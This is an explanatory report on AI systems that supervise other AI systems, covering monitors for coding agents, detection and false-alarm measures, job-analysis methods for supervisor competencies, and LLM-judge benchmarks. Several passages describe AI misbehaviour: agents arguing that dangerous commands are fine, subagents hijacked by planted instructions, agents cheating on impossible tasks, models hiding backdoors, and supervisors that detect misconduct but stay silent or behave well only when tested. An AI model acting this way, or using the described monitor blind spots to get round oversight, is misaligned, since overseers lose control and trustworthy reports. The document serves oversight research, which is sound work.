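# What AI systems need in order to supervise other AI systems, and how to test for it

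## What an AI supervisor does and how its performance is scored

An AI supervisor is an AI system that judges, monitors, audits or directs another AI system, its supervisee. Companies and researchers use supervisors to grade answers, watch software agents at work, search models for hidden faults and manage teams of agents. The need for them has grown as agents have begun to work unattended for hours.

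Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, ran a coding agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. one night, and it left him three proposed code changes. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a set of customer accounts on the website of the agent's maker, Anthropic, describes the session. While the agent ran, a second model checked its riskier actions and could block them. A human rejoins such a session if the agent asks for one, or after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

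OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a model that works for hours or days. A second model reads the whole transcript as it grows, and can pause the session and alert the user. A transcript, which some papers call a trace, records one run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where available, written reasoning. Users can read the transcript themselves, but those who don't will learn only what the second model flags.

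### Why AI systems get this work

The most obvious reason to use AI supervisors is the volume of AI output. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using AI to write at least 75% of their new code. They expect the amount of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents can act faster than a person can review, or in areas the reviewer doesn't know.

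People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a test with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the supervising model blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the published comparison covers only the dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much harmless work either side would have stopped. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers also concede that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone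 who actually reads every command.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of how a weaker human or model can reliably supervise a more capable one. Its meaning has changed over time. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making good use of scarce human attention during training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used it to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the main families of methods, including debate, where two systems argue before a weaker judge, and process supervision, which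 checks each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

The AI supervisors in daily use mostly make up for a shortage of human attention, which makes them easier to test than supervisors that make up for a shortage of skill. Someone without time to read every transcript can still open any one of them and check the supervisor's verdict, but someone without the skill to judge the work may read the transcript and still not know whether the verdict is right.

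### Four roles

| Role | What it receives | What it decides | What it can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | One or more outputs, usually with a scoring guide | A score, label or ranking | Nothing directly; people or a training process act on the score |
| Monitor | A transcript, whole or in part, during or after the task | Whether the transcript shows misconduct | Block an action, pause the session or alert someone; after the task, only report |
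| Auditing agent | A model's responses to questions and tests that the auditing agent picks | Whether the model has a behaviour that nobody described in advance | Run another test, then report |
| Lead agent | The overall task, and reports from the subagents that do the parts | Who does what, and whether the result is good enough | Reassign, repeat or combine the work |

Designers choose what a supervisor sees, and showing it more doesn't always help. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own prose, because an agent can produce persuasive reasons why a dangerous command is fine, and the tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. When the engineers put this material back, the monitor did worse on their test of overreaching actions. But without it, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor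 can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

The last column of the table matters as much as the others. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures before or while they happen, from oversight, which mostly detects and repairs them afterwards. The paper is about human supervisors, but the distinction also applies to the AI roles. The same model exercises control when it blocks a command, and oversight when it reads the transcript the next morning.

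A lead agent is an awkward case because it is usually supervised too. In a subagent's session, the lead agent's instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so a task that no human asked for looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its monitor when the lead agent delegates work, and again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read during the task has hijacked it.

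### The basic measures

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of bad cases that a supervisor flags. Some papers report its complement, the miss rate, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does in its tests of monitors. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the supervisor flags by mistake. A supervisor can get a perfect detection rate by flagging everything, or a perfect false-alarm rate by flagging nothing, so neither number means much alone. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging the share of bad cases flagged and the share of good cases passed. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, which is why *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses it as the main score.

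In practice, lowering one rate tends to raise the other. Anthropic's monitor has a fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, that raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Balanced accuracy is about 92% for the first stage alone and 91% for the pair. Anthropic deploys the pair despite its slightly lower score. This is reasonable because nearly all real traffic is harmless, and a monitor that stops one harmless command in twelve would be frustrating to work with.

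Precision takes the mix of traffic into account. It is the share of flags that turn out to be right. Write *p* for the share of all cases that are bad, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain misconduct. It detects 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, so its balanced accuracy is 94%. It flags 9 bad transcripts and about 200 good ones. A person who reviews the flagged transcripts would therefore find misconduct in only about 4% of them, which is the monitor's precision. If 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were bad, the same monitor would flag 900 correctly and 180 wrongly, and its precision would be 83%.

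Whether 4% is tolerable depends on the consequences of a flag. Reading 209 transcripts is far less work than reading 10,000. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once by another route, but in other settings it does real damage. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates a break-even precision for monitors that interrupt a model mid-reasoning when they suspect an error. For one small Llama model, false alarms disrupted sound reasoning so often that 56% to 59% of the monitor's flags would have to be right for it to do any net good. In another case, more than 70% of the flags could be wrong and the monitor would still help.

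Reliability is the degree to which a supervisor gives the same verdict when it runs again on the same case. Researchers often report a related measure, agreement between two supervisors, but raw agreement is misleadingly high when the supervisors are looking for something rare. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), two AI judges from different vendors agreed on 93.0% of the verdicts for one code, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only .52. Those two figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. On a second code, raw agreement was barely higher, at 95.4%, but kappa was .89.

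Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, here that the supervisor will do its job in use. Anthropic's two-stage monitor missed 17% of the real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, so the synthetic test alone would have made it look much more reliable. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a rough 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Later in the year, the safety company Apollo Research attacked a newer version of the monitor with synthetic misconduct, and after repairs the miss rate was 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic.

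### Ground truth and its substitutes

Every measure above except reliability assumes that someone knows independently which cases were bad. These known answers are called the ground truth, and getting them is the hardest part of testing a supervisor, because people most want a supervisor where its verdicts are hard to check.

Precision is easy to measure because a person can read the flagged cases. Detection is much harder to measure. In the illustration, the monitor passed about 9,800 transcripts, including the one bad transcript it missed, and a reviewer who reads 500 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it. Anthropic's set has only 52 real cases for a related reason: the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to notice and label it. The set therefore probably leans towards the kind of danger that people notice.

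All this assumes that a reviewer recognises misconduct when it sees it. Manheim and Homewood point out that a second review can catch a failure missed through an ordinary mistake, but not one missed because the reviewer doesn't understand what that kind of failure looks like.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, most commonly planted faults. *Truthgate* (2026) put coding agents on impossible tasks and tested a supervising model on scripted cheats. The supervisor caught all 140 and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless decoys. It also caught all 55 cheats that agents committed on their own, which is decent evidence that the scripted ones were not unnaturally easy. The decoy result is weaker evidence, because a supervisor with a true false-alarm rate of 14% would still raise no false alarms on 20 decoys about one time in twenty, and the illustration shows how much even a 2% rate matters.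 Planted faults can also be too crude. Engels and colleagues had models hide backdoors in short programs, and they admit that the results were simpler than real exploits and often obvious to a human. Nor can planted faults test whether a supervisor would catch kinds of misconduct that the testers didn't think of.

A second approach is to train a model to misbehave in a known way and test whether the supervisor finds out. The evaluator then knows the right answer about the whole model, which is needed to score an auditing agent. However, faults that emerge by accident in ordinary training may not show up in the same way as deliberate ones.

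Tasks with checkable answers, such as exam questions or mathematics, avoid the problem of realism but test only part of a supervisor's job. Open-ended agent work often has no answer key, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes, so a good score on mathematics is weak evidence that a supervisor can recognise careless research.

The remaining option is to use expert labels. These can cover open-ended work, but experts disagree. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), three people checked the same fifty transcripts for one behaviour and marked it in two, six and none of them, respectively. The consensus of six AI coders marked it in seven. The AI coders may have over-read the transcripts, or the people may have missed cases; the labels don't show which. Expert labels also cap measured performance at the expert's level, because a supervisor that notices more than the expert is scored as wrong wherever the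 two differ.

Other AI systems can miss flaws when they certify the ground truth, even if they agree with each other. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had two leading models check the 40 scenarios in a test for monitors, and both judged all of them sound. A simple statistical check then found a flaw that both had missed: the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing it overturned three of the study's own findings.

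### Three reasons a supervisor fails

A supervisor can score poorly because it lacks the ability, because it lacks the information or procedure it needs, or because it is not disposed to do the job. These causes call for very different remedies, so it is worth finding out which cause applies.

Xu's experiment shows how monitors can fail because they lack a procedure. They had to notice when an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. Some leaks were obvious, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, and a 20-line program caught all of them. Nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, not far above guessing. In a separate comparison, Xu told monitors to check whether the field contained the right kind of value, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which shows that they already had the ability to do much of the task. In other scenarios, the leaked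 value looked exactly like a genuine one. The same advice didn't help in those cases because the transcript did not contain the answer, and a more capable monitor would have done no better.

If a supervisor has the facts and knows what to look for but still fails, it lacks the necessary ability. Anthropic's monitor may be an example. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The engineers tried rewording its instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Job analysis, a method from occupational psychology, can identify the abilities each role requires by examining the tasks that make up the job.

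Disposition is harder to assess. Bowman and colleagues' experimental design requires human experts to have the skills to oversee the task and to make a good-faith effort to use them. An AI supervisor could have the skills but not make the effort, for example by noticing misconduct and not reporting it. Under Bowman and colleagues' working test for models, a system is misaligned if it performs poorly when simply asked to do a task but well after a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples. Xu's monitors come close to failing this test, but nothing suggests that they were unwilling; they had not been told what to look for. A tester who suspects bad faith therefore has to supply the information and the procedure first, then see which failures remain. Even then, a good score does not prove good faith, because a supervisor that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might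 do the job only when it counts towards the score.

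## Deriving a supervisor's competencies from its job

Job analysis breaks a job into tasks and works out what a worker needs to perform them. Employers use it to decide what to test for when they hire or promote. Nobody appears to have published a job analysis of the AI supervisor's role. Anyone who wants one has to build it from accounts of how people supervise machines and from methods researchers devised for AI systems in other jobs.

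### From tasks to tests

Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, describe the usual procedure in a chapter published by the OECD. An analyst lists the specific things a worker does, then infers which knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics the worker needs. Tests measure these, and the analyst then checks whether the scores relate to job performance.

For a supervisor of coding agents, the knowledge might include what a given command does to a project's history. Reading a code change is a skill, keeping track of a long transcript is more of a general ability, and readiness to report bad news is one of the "other characteristics". Dorsey and Oppler also separate what a worker can do from what a worker will do, with the second depending on factors such as motivation and stress tolerance. This distinction is close to the one between a supervisor's ability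 and its disposition.

Before inferring competencies, analysts usually ask people who know the job to rate each task for its importance and for the damage a mistake would cause. A supervisor might spend nearly all its time on routine code changes, and only twice a year see an agent about to delete a live database. Preventing the deletion would be near the bottom of a list ranked by frequency, but rating the damage from a mistake keeps it from dropping off.

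Dorsey and Oppler propose four steps for applying occupational data to AI. Their aim is to compare AI with the demands of a whole economy:

1. Choose a database of occupations. They suggest O*NET, the US Department of Labor's system, which covers nearly 1,000.
2. Pick a sample. A professional exam may have 160 questions, so one exam per occupation would require about 160,000 expert judgements. Taking one occupation from each of 16 career clusters reduces this to 2,560.
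3. Ask panels of computer scientists, work psychologists and people who hold the jobs what AI systems can do, using both broad descriptions of the work and specific tasks or exam questions.
4. Compare the answers. If the broad descriptions lead to the same conclusions as the specific ones, researchers can apply them to occupations outside the sample.

An analyst studying one job doesn't need to sample occupations, but still has to choose a level of detail. "Detects problems" applies to every supervisor but is too vague to help a tester much. "Notices when an agent overwrites a shared branch" is easy to test, but irrelevant to a supervisor of customer-service agents. Dorsey and Oppler expect the right level to depend on how the results will be used.

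The panel is a bigger difficulty because AI systems hold this job. The nearest human equivalents are people who supervise AI agents. Even a well-chosen panel can agree and be wrong, and Dorsey and Oppler warn that expert agreement doesn't establish validity. Their four steps don't include comparing the panel's judgements with how AI systems actually perform the work, which is needed to establish it.

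### Where a task list could come from

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the supervision of automated systems, such as autopilots and industrial robots, as five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues examined how well these stages fit the supervision of coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each on their own projects with their usual agents. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised the work.

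| Sheridan's stage | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Plan | Wrote down goals, limits and success criteria, which also served as the agent's first instructions |
| Teach | Prompted the agent again after finding a fault |
| Monitor | Watched the agent work, left it alone for a while, or reviewed the finished result |
| Intervene | Stopped the agent and planned again, redirected it, or fixed the code by hand |
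| Learn | Updated instruction files and documents for later tasks |

Park and colleagues count seven stages, including waiting and reviewing as separate stages. Most of these also apply to an AI supervisor, but waiting doesn't, since developers wait because they have other things to do. The researchers acknowledge that they may have influenced the results by showing the developers Sheridan's stages before the developers drew their diagrams.

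The researchers also read 102 Reddit discussions, containing 12,912 comments. In an initial sample of 30 discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. People may have more to say about review, so these counts don't show that it matters five times as much. But the comments help break review into smaller tasks. Developers check that an agent built what they asked for and added nothing else. They also look for repetitive or overly defensive code that passes its tests.

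Developers already delegate review to other agents more than any other stage. One developer used models from several companies because each has its own blind spots. Another ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single review of everything had produced generic advice. If that experience is typical, reviewing code is too broad to be a single competency. The study didn't measure whether any of these arrangements worked.

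A supervisor may have the skills for every task on such a list and still be unable to use them. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a human overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives none.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response.
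- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

These conditions need some adapting for an AI supervisor. Its causal power is its permission to block, pause or report. Its epistemic access depends on what its designers show it and how well it understands the material. A supervisor that obeys instructions planted in a transcript has lost something like self-control. Fitting intentions correspond to the supervisor's disposition.

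Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as making the conditions easier to meet. They also list 16 examples of factors that help or hinder oversight. Only six, such as expertise and exhaustion, describe the overseer. The others describe the system or the workplace, such as the options for intervening and the time available. A list of competencies can therefore cover only part of what makes oversight work.

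The analyst also has to decide which kind of oversight the job involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks, and checks on legal and contractual compliance. A model that reliably blocks dangerous commands might be poor at noticing that an agent's error rate has slowly risen over a month.

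The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law. Under *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article's fourth paragraph, which Sterz and colleagues quote from the version approved in 2024, lists what providers must enable overseers to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
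- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. These rules require a human overseer, so an AI supervisor could assist that person but not replace them. Article 14's requirements are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

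The Act is more useful for naming a supervisor's competencies than for testing them. Article 26 doesn't define "necessary competence", and Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. An AI supervisor can have the same gap. For example, Anthropic's monitor doesn't see tool results.

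### Two ways to specify what an AI system needs

In one example from psychiatry, experts wrote the list. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to conduct a patient's first interview. The researchers decided what to test using Delphi panels, in which experts typically rate proposals separately, see how the group responded and rate them again. One panel agreed on 21 safety risks, and another agreed on 18 relational competencies in five domains. The researchers used both lists to create 256 simulated patients intended to provoke unsafe behaviour.

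The trained model treated an acute risk as less urgent than it was in 12.9% of these cases, compared with 30.5% for the model it was built from. Because the researchers listed dangers as well as competencies, they could test for particular failures, and someone specifying an AI supervisor could do the same. A clinician who probes too hard may lose the patient's trust, and one who mostly reassures may never reach a diagnosis. A supervisor can likewise interrupt too often or too rarely. But psychiatry, unlike AI supervision, is an established profession with experts who have done the job for years. The study also used simulated patients and psychiatrists playing patients, so it can't show that the 18 competencies predict good care.

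*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) takes a more general approach. It starts with 18 mental capabilities, such as planning, working memory and understanding what other people think. Two language models rated about 19,500 test questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability they required. The researchers then inferred a system's capabilities from which questions it got right. Questions that require one capability often require others too, so they merged the capabilities into eight groups to tell their effects apart.

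Separately, 410 employees in six fields picked the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities they considered most important. The researchers used these points as weights to calculate how well each of six AI systems suited each activity.

The employees' answers support the earlier point about frequency. Checking ranked third of 18 activities in importance, ahead of computer use, but it took 10.2 hours a week, while computer use took 15.7. All six AI systems were strong in factual memory and language and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. The differences between systems were smaller than the differences across capabilities within each system. Most of the six were small or older models, and the researchers tested them without the tools that deployed agents use, so the measured capability levels are a poor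 guide to today's best agents.

The method can miss capabilities that a supervisor needs. The two rating models gave conflicting ratings of how much the questions required attention and inhibitory control, or prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both capabilities. A monitor reading a long transcript needs something like each of them. Employees also rarely chose metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking, perhaps because people seldom notice themselves using it, but a supervisor needs it to judge when to call a human.

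Prunty and colleagues note the more basic limitation that they measured how important each capability is, but not how much of it the work requires. Their scores can show which system suits an activity best, but not whether any system is good enough.

### A worked example

The following illustrative table describes a supervisor that checks a coding agent's plan, watches the agent work and reviews the result. The supervisor's tasks come mainly from the developers' workflow above, and the minimum levels are invented. A lead agent would need further competencies because it also divides up the work.

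| Task | Competency | Observable test | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the plan before work starts | Finds missing limits and success criteria | Give it plans from which a tester has removed one requirement | Identifies 80% of the gaps |
| Watch the agent work | Recognises actions the user didn't authorise | Mix transcripts that contain overreach with similar but permitted actions | Flags 90% of the overreach |
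| Review the finished code | Finds defects that the existing tests miss | Plant defects in code that passes all its tests | Finds 75% of the defects |
| Send faulty work back | Explains a fault well enough for an agent to fix it | Give its explanation to a fresh agent and run a hidden test on the repair | 70% of the repairs pass |
| Refer a decision to a human | Recognises when it lacks the information or authority to decide | Mix cases that the transcript can settle with cases that it can't | Refers 95% of the cases that need a human |

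The tests that ask for a flag or a referral also need sound cases. Suppose the supervisor may wrongly flag at most 5% of them.

The cost of an error can help to set a minimum. Suppose the agents complete 1,000 runs a month and 10 of them need a human decision. If the company can tolerate one missed referral every two months, the supervisor may miss 0.5 in 10, so it must catch 95%. With *b* cases that need action and *m* tolerable misses over the same period, the required detection rate is:

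$$D_{\min} = 1 - \frac{m}{b}$$

At the 5% limit on false alarms, the supervisor would also make about 50 needless referrals among the other 990 runs, so people would handle about 60 referrals a month to make 10 decisions. If that is too many, the limit has to be lowered.

The minimum for checking plans can be lower, since a later review may still catch what the supervisor missed. Where nobody can estimate how much harm an error would do, Dorsey and Oppler point to the Bookmark method, which test designers use to set pass marks. In this method, experts identify the hardest question that a minimally qualified candidate would probably answer correctly.

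### Why an average can hide a disqualifying weakness

Suppose two supervisors take the five tests and both stay within the limit on false alarms. The weights reflect each task's share of the job, so referring decisions to a human counts for only 10%. These figures are also invented.

| Competency | Weight | Minimum | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds gaps in plans | 15% | 80 | 92 | 82 |
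| Recognises unauthorised actions | 25% | 90 | 94 | 92 |
| Finds defects that tests miss | 30% | 75 | 93 | 80 |
| Explains faults | 20% | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| Refers decisions to a human | 10% | 95 | 40 | 96 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **87.2** | **83.9** |

Supervisor A has the higher average score, but it would miss six of the 10 decisions a month that need a human, while B would miss fewer than one. Setting a separate minimum for each competency rules A out.

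Prunty and colleagues' formula can make weak scores count for more. For a system with capability level *θ<sub>k</sub>* on capability *k*, and a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* for how much that capability matters, its suitability is:

$$S = \left(\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of *p* let strengths make up for less, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest capability counts. The researchers use *p* = 0, the geometric mean, by default. If we treat the test scores above as capability levels, A still leads at *p* = 0, by 85.0 to 83.6, but B leads at *p* = −1, by 83.3 to 81.7. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of *p*, and neither result shows whether a supervisor is good enough.

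Judging every supervisor by its weakest score doesn't solve this either. A supervisor that scored 90 on all five tests would beat B, whose lowest score is 75. But 75 is enough for explaining faults, and 90 is too low for referring decisions to a human.

Schmidgall and colleagues' results include a real example of a model that did well overall but had a serious weakness. Psychiatrists who read the transcripts rated the trained model above the original in 76.7% of paired interviews. The trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews.

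Strict minimums take many test cases to verify and can reject adequate supervisors. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a supervisor refers at least 95% of the right cases needs 59 test cases without a miss. And if each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of failing an adequate supervisor by chance, about 23% of adequate supervisors will fail at least one. It therefore makes sense to reserve strict minimums for errors that nothing else will catch. Sometimes a simple rule can take over the task. If software automatically requests human approval before any agent deletes a database, for example, the supervisor doesn't need to be as good at recognising that situation.

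### What the method takes for granted

Analyses of human jobs leave out many basic abilities because employers can assume them. Prunty and colleagues note that hiring tests concentrate on what distinguishes one adult from another, and take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted. An employer who hires someone able to find subtle security flaws doesn't check that the person can tell a blood group from a delivery address. Yet the language models in Xu's experiment did little better than guessing on a test that included errors of that kind. An AI system's success at a hard task is weak evidence that it will succeed at an easier one.

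Employers can also assume that a worker's skills are fairly stable, but an AI supervisor's performance can change when its maker updates the model or when someone rewrites its instructions, as Xu did. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions, information and tools tested, and the tester has to repeat the test when any of these changes.

Other assumptions are about how the supervisor will behave. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that social norms and institutions make delegating work to people tolerably safe, and that AI systems lack these constraints. A human reviewer knows to ignore a code comment that reads "approve this change" without being told, and has a job and a reputation to lose. A task list copied from human work will therefore probably leave out resisting planted instructions, or reporting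 honestly on a copy of the supervisor's own model. The analyst has to add such items, partly by studying how AI supervisors have failed.

A further objection is that AI systems may do the same work differently from people. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and memory for procedures, while AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. If so, a system could score poorly on the capabilities that human programmers need and still write good code, or score well on them and write bad code.

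This objection weakens the step from tasks to underlying abilities far more than the task list itself. A company needs unauthorised deletions stopped, whatever mental process the supervisor uses. A tester can present supervisors with unauthorised deletions and count how many they stop, without first deciding whether the job requires working memory. A list based on human work remains useful when testers check every competency directly in this way.

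A drawback of direct testing, which Dorsey and Oppler describe, is that specific tests don't generalise well. A supervisor that passes tests on one company's web software may need new tests before it oversees agents working on medical devices. It is also hard to check whether test scores predict performance in use, because few of the problems a supervisor misses there are ever discovered.

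## Judges that grade other models' answers

Judging looks like the simplest of the four supervisory roles, because a judge receives a finished answer and only has to return a verdict. Companies already rely heavily on judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments.

### How a judge works

The designer writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer, a rubric (the scoring guide) and the required format for the verdict. A program then extracts the score or label from the judge's reply. The prompt can also include examples of how to reach a verdict. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), such examples improved most judges with at least 14 billion parameters, but most smaller ones couldn't use them.

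Some judges score one answer at a time. Others see two answers and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A judge that compares two answers doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but the better answer may still be bad.

A language model can draw distinctions that a simple rule misses. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether AI-written court rulings repeated a false statement that the researchers had planted in a lawyer's argument. A program that searched for set phrases marked 396 of 3,832 rulings as repeating it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model used as a grader, reclassified 341 of these as corrections, typically because the ruling quoted the false statement to reject it. The grader had to support each classification with a quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the ruling.

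Judges' verdicts are used mainly to score models in benchmarks and to reward them in training. A supervisee rewarded this way learns to produce whatever the judge marks highly. Developers also train reward models, which return a number predicting how much people would like an answer. A faulty judge makes a benchmark misleading, and in training it can change the supervisee itself.

Using language models to grade other models' answers took off in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs. Researchers could then ask a language model to compare the same pairs and count how often it agreed with the experts.

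### Current benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose models as judges on MT-Bench and two benchmarks published in 2025. RewardBench was designed for reward models but can also be used to test other judges. In the table, raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the benchmark's label, and kappa adjusts that share for agreement expected by chance.

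| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | What makes an answer "better" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Experts preferred it | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | It is objectively correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | The benchmark lists it as the chosen answer | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

JudgeBench separates the judges best. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released between 2024 and 2026, scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on it, while their MT-Bench scores stayed at about 0.45. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge can evidently be good at predicting which answer people like but bad at telling which is right, so a high MT-Bench score is poor evidence that it can grade mathematics.

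These scores date from spring 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The researchers turned off the written reasoning of seven models to make the comparison even, which may have lowered those models' scores. All three benchmarks contain only English text. Among newer tests, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) covers several languages, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) covers agents' work.

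### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a human passes 90% of answers and so does a judge, but the judge picks its passes at random. They will both pass 81% of the answers and both fail 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. If a real judge with the same pass rate agrees with the human 85% of the time, it has beaten chance by only three points out of a possible 18. Cohen's kappa is this fraction, where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance:

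$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

Out of 200 answers, the human fails 20, and this judge catches only five of those. Its balanced accuracy is 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, even though its 85% agreement with humans sounds high.

Norman and colleagues find that raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. They describe MT-Bench's labels as evenly divided between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, so chance agreement should be about a third. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report values around 0.48. The likely reason is that their raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, which doesn't have this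 problem with ties, GPT-5.4's 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.88, almost exactly what the formula predicts for a choice between two equally likely options. Norman and colleagues also claim that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it.

However, kappa can't correct for unreliable human labels. Xie and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three people, and kappa was 0.63 for court rulings and 0.68 for parliamentary reports. But the people differed widely on, for example, whether a report had dropped the caveats that a witness attached to a claim. The share of cited claims they marked as having this problem ranged from 14% to 85%, depending on the person.

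### Position, length and authorship

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of the order in which it sees them. Researchers test for this by showing the judge every pair in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Norman and colleagues found that one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen 3 8B as the judge and about 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of 50%.

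Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most consistent judges, scoring 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers reran it on the same cases. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 1, so a high consistency score alone is not evidence that a judge's verdicts are good.

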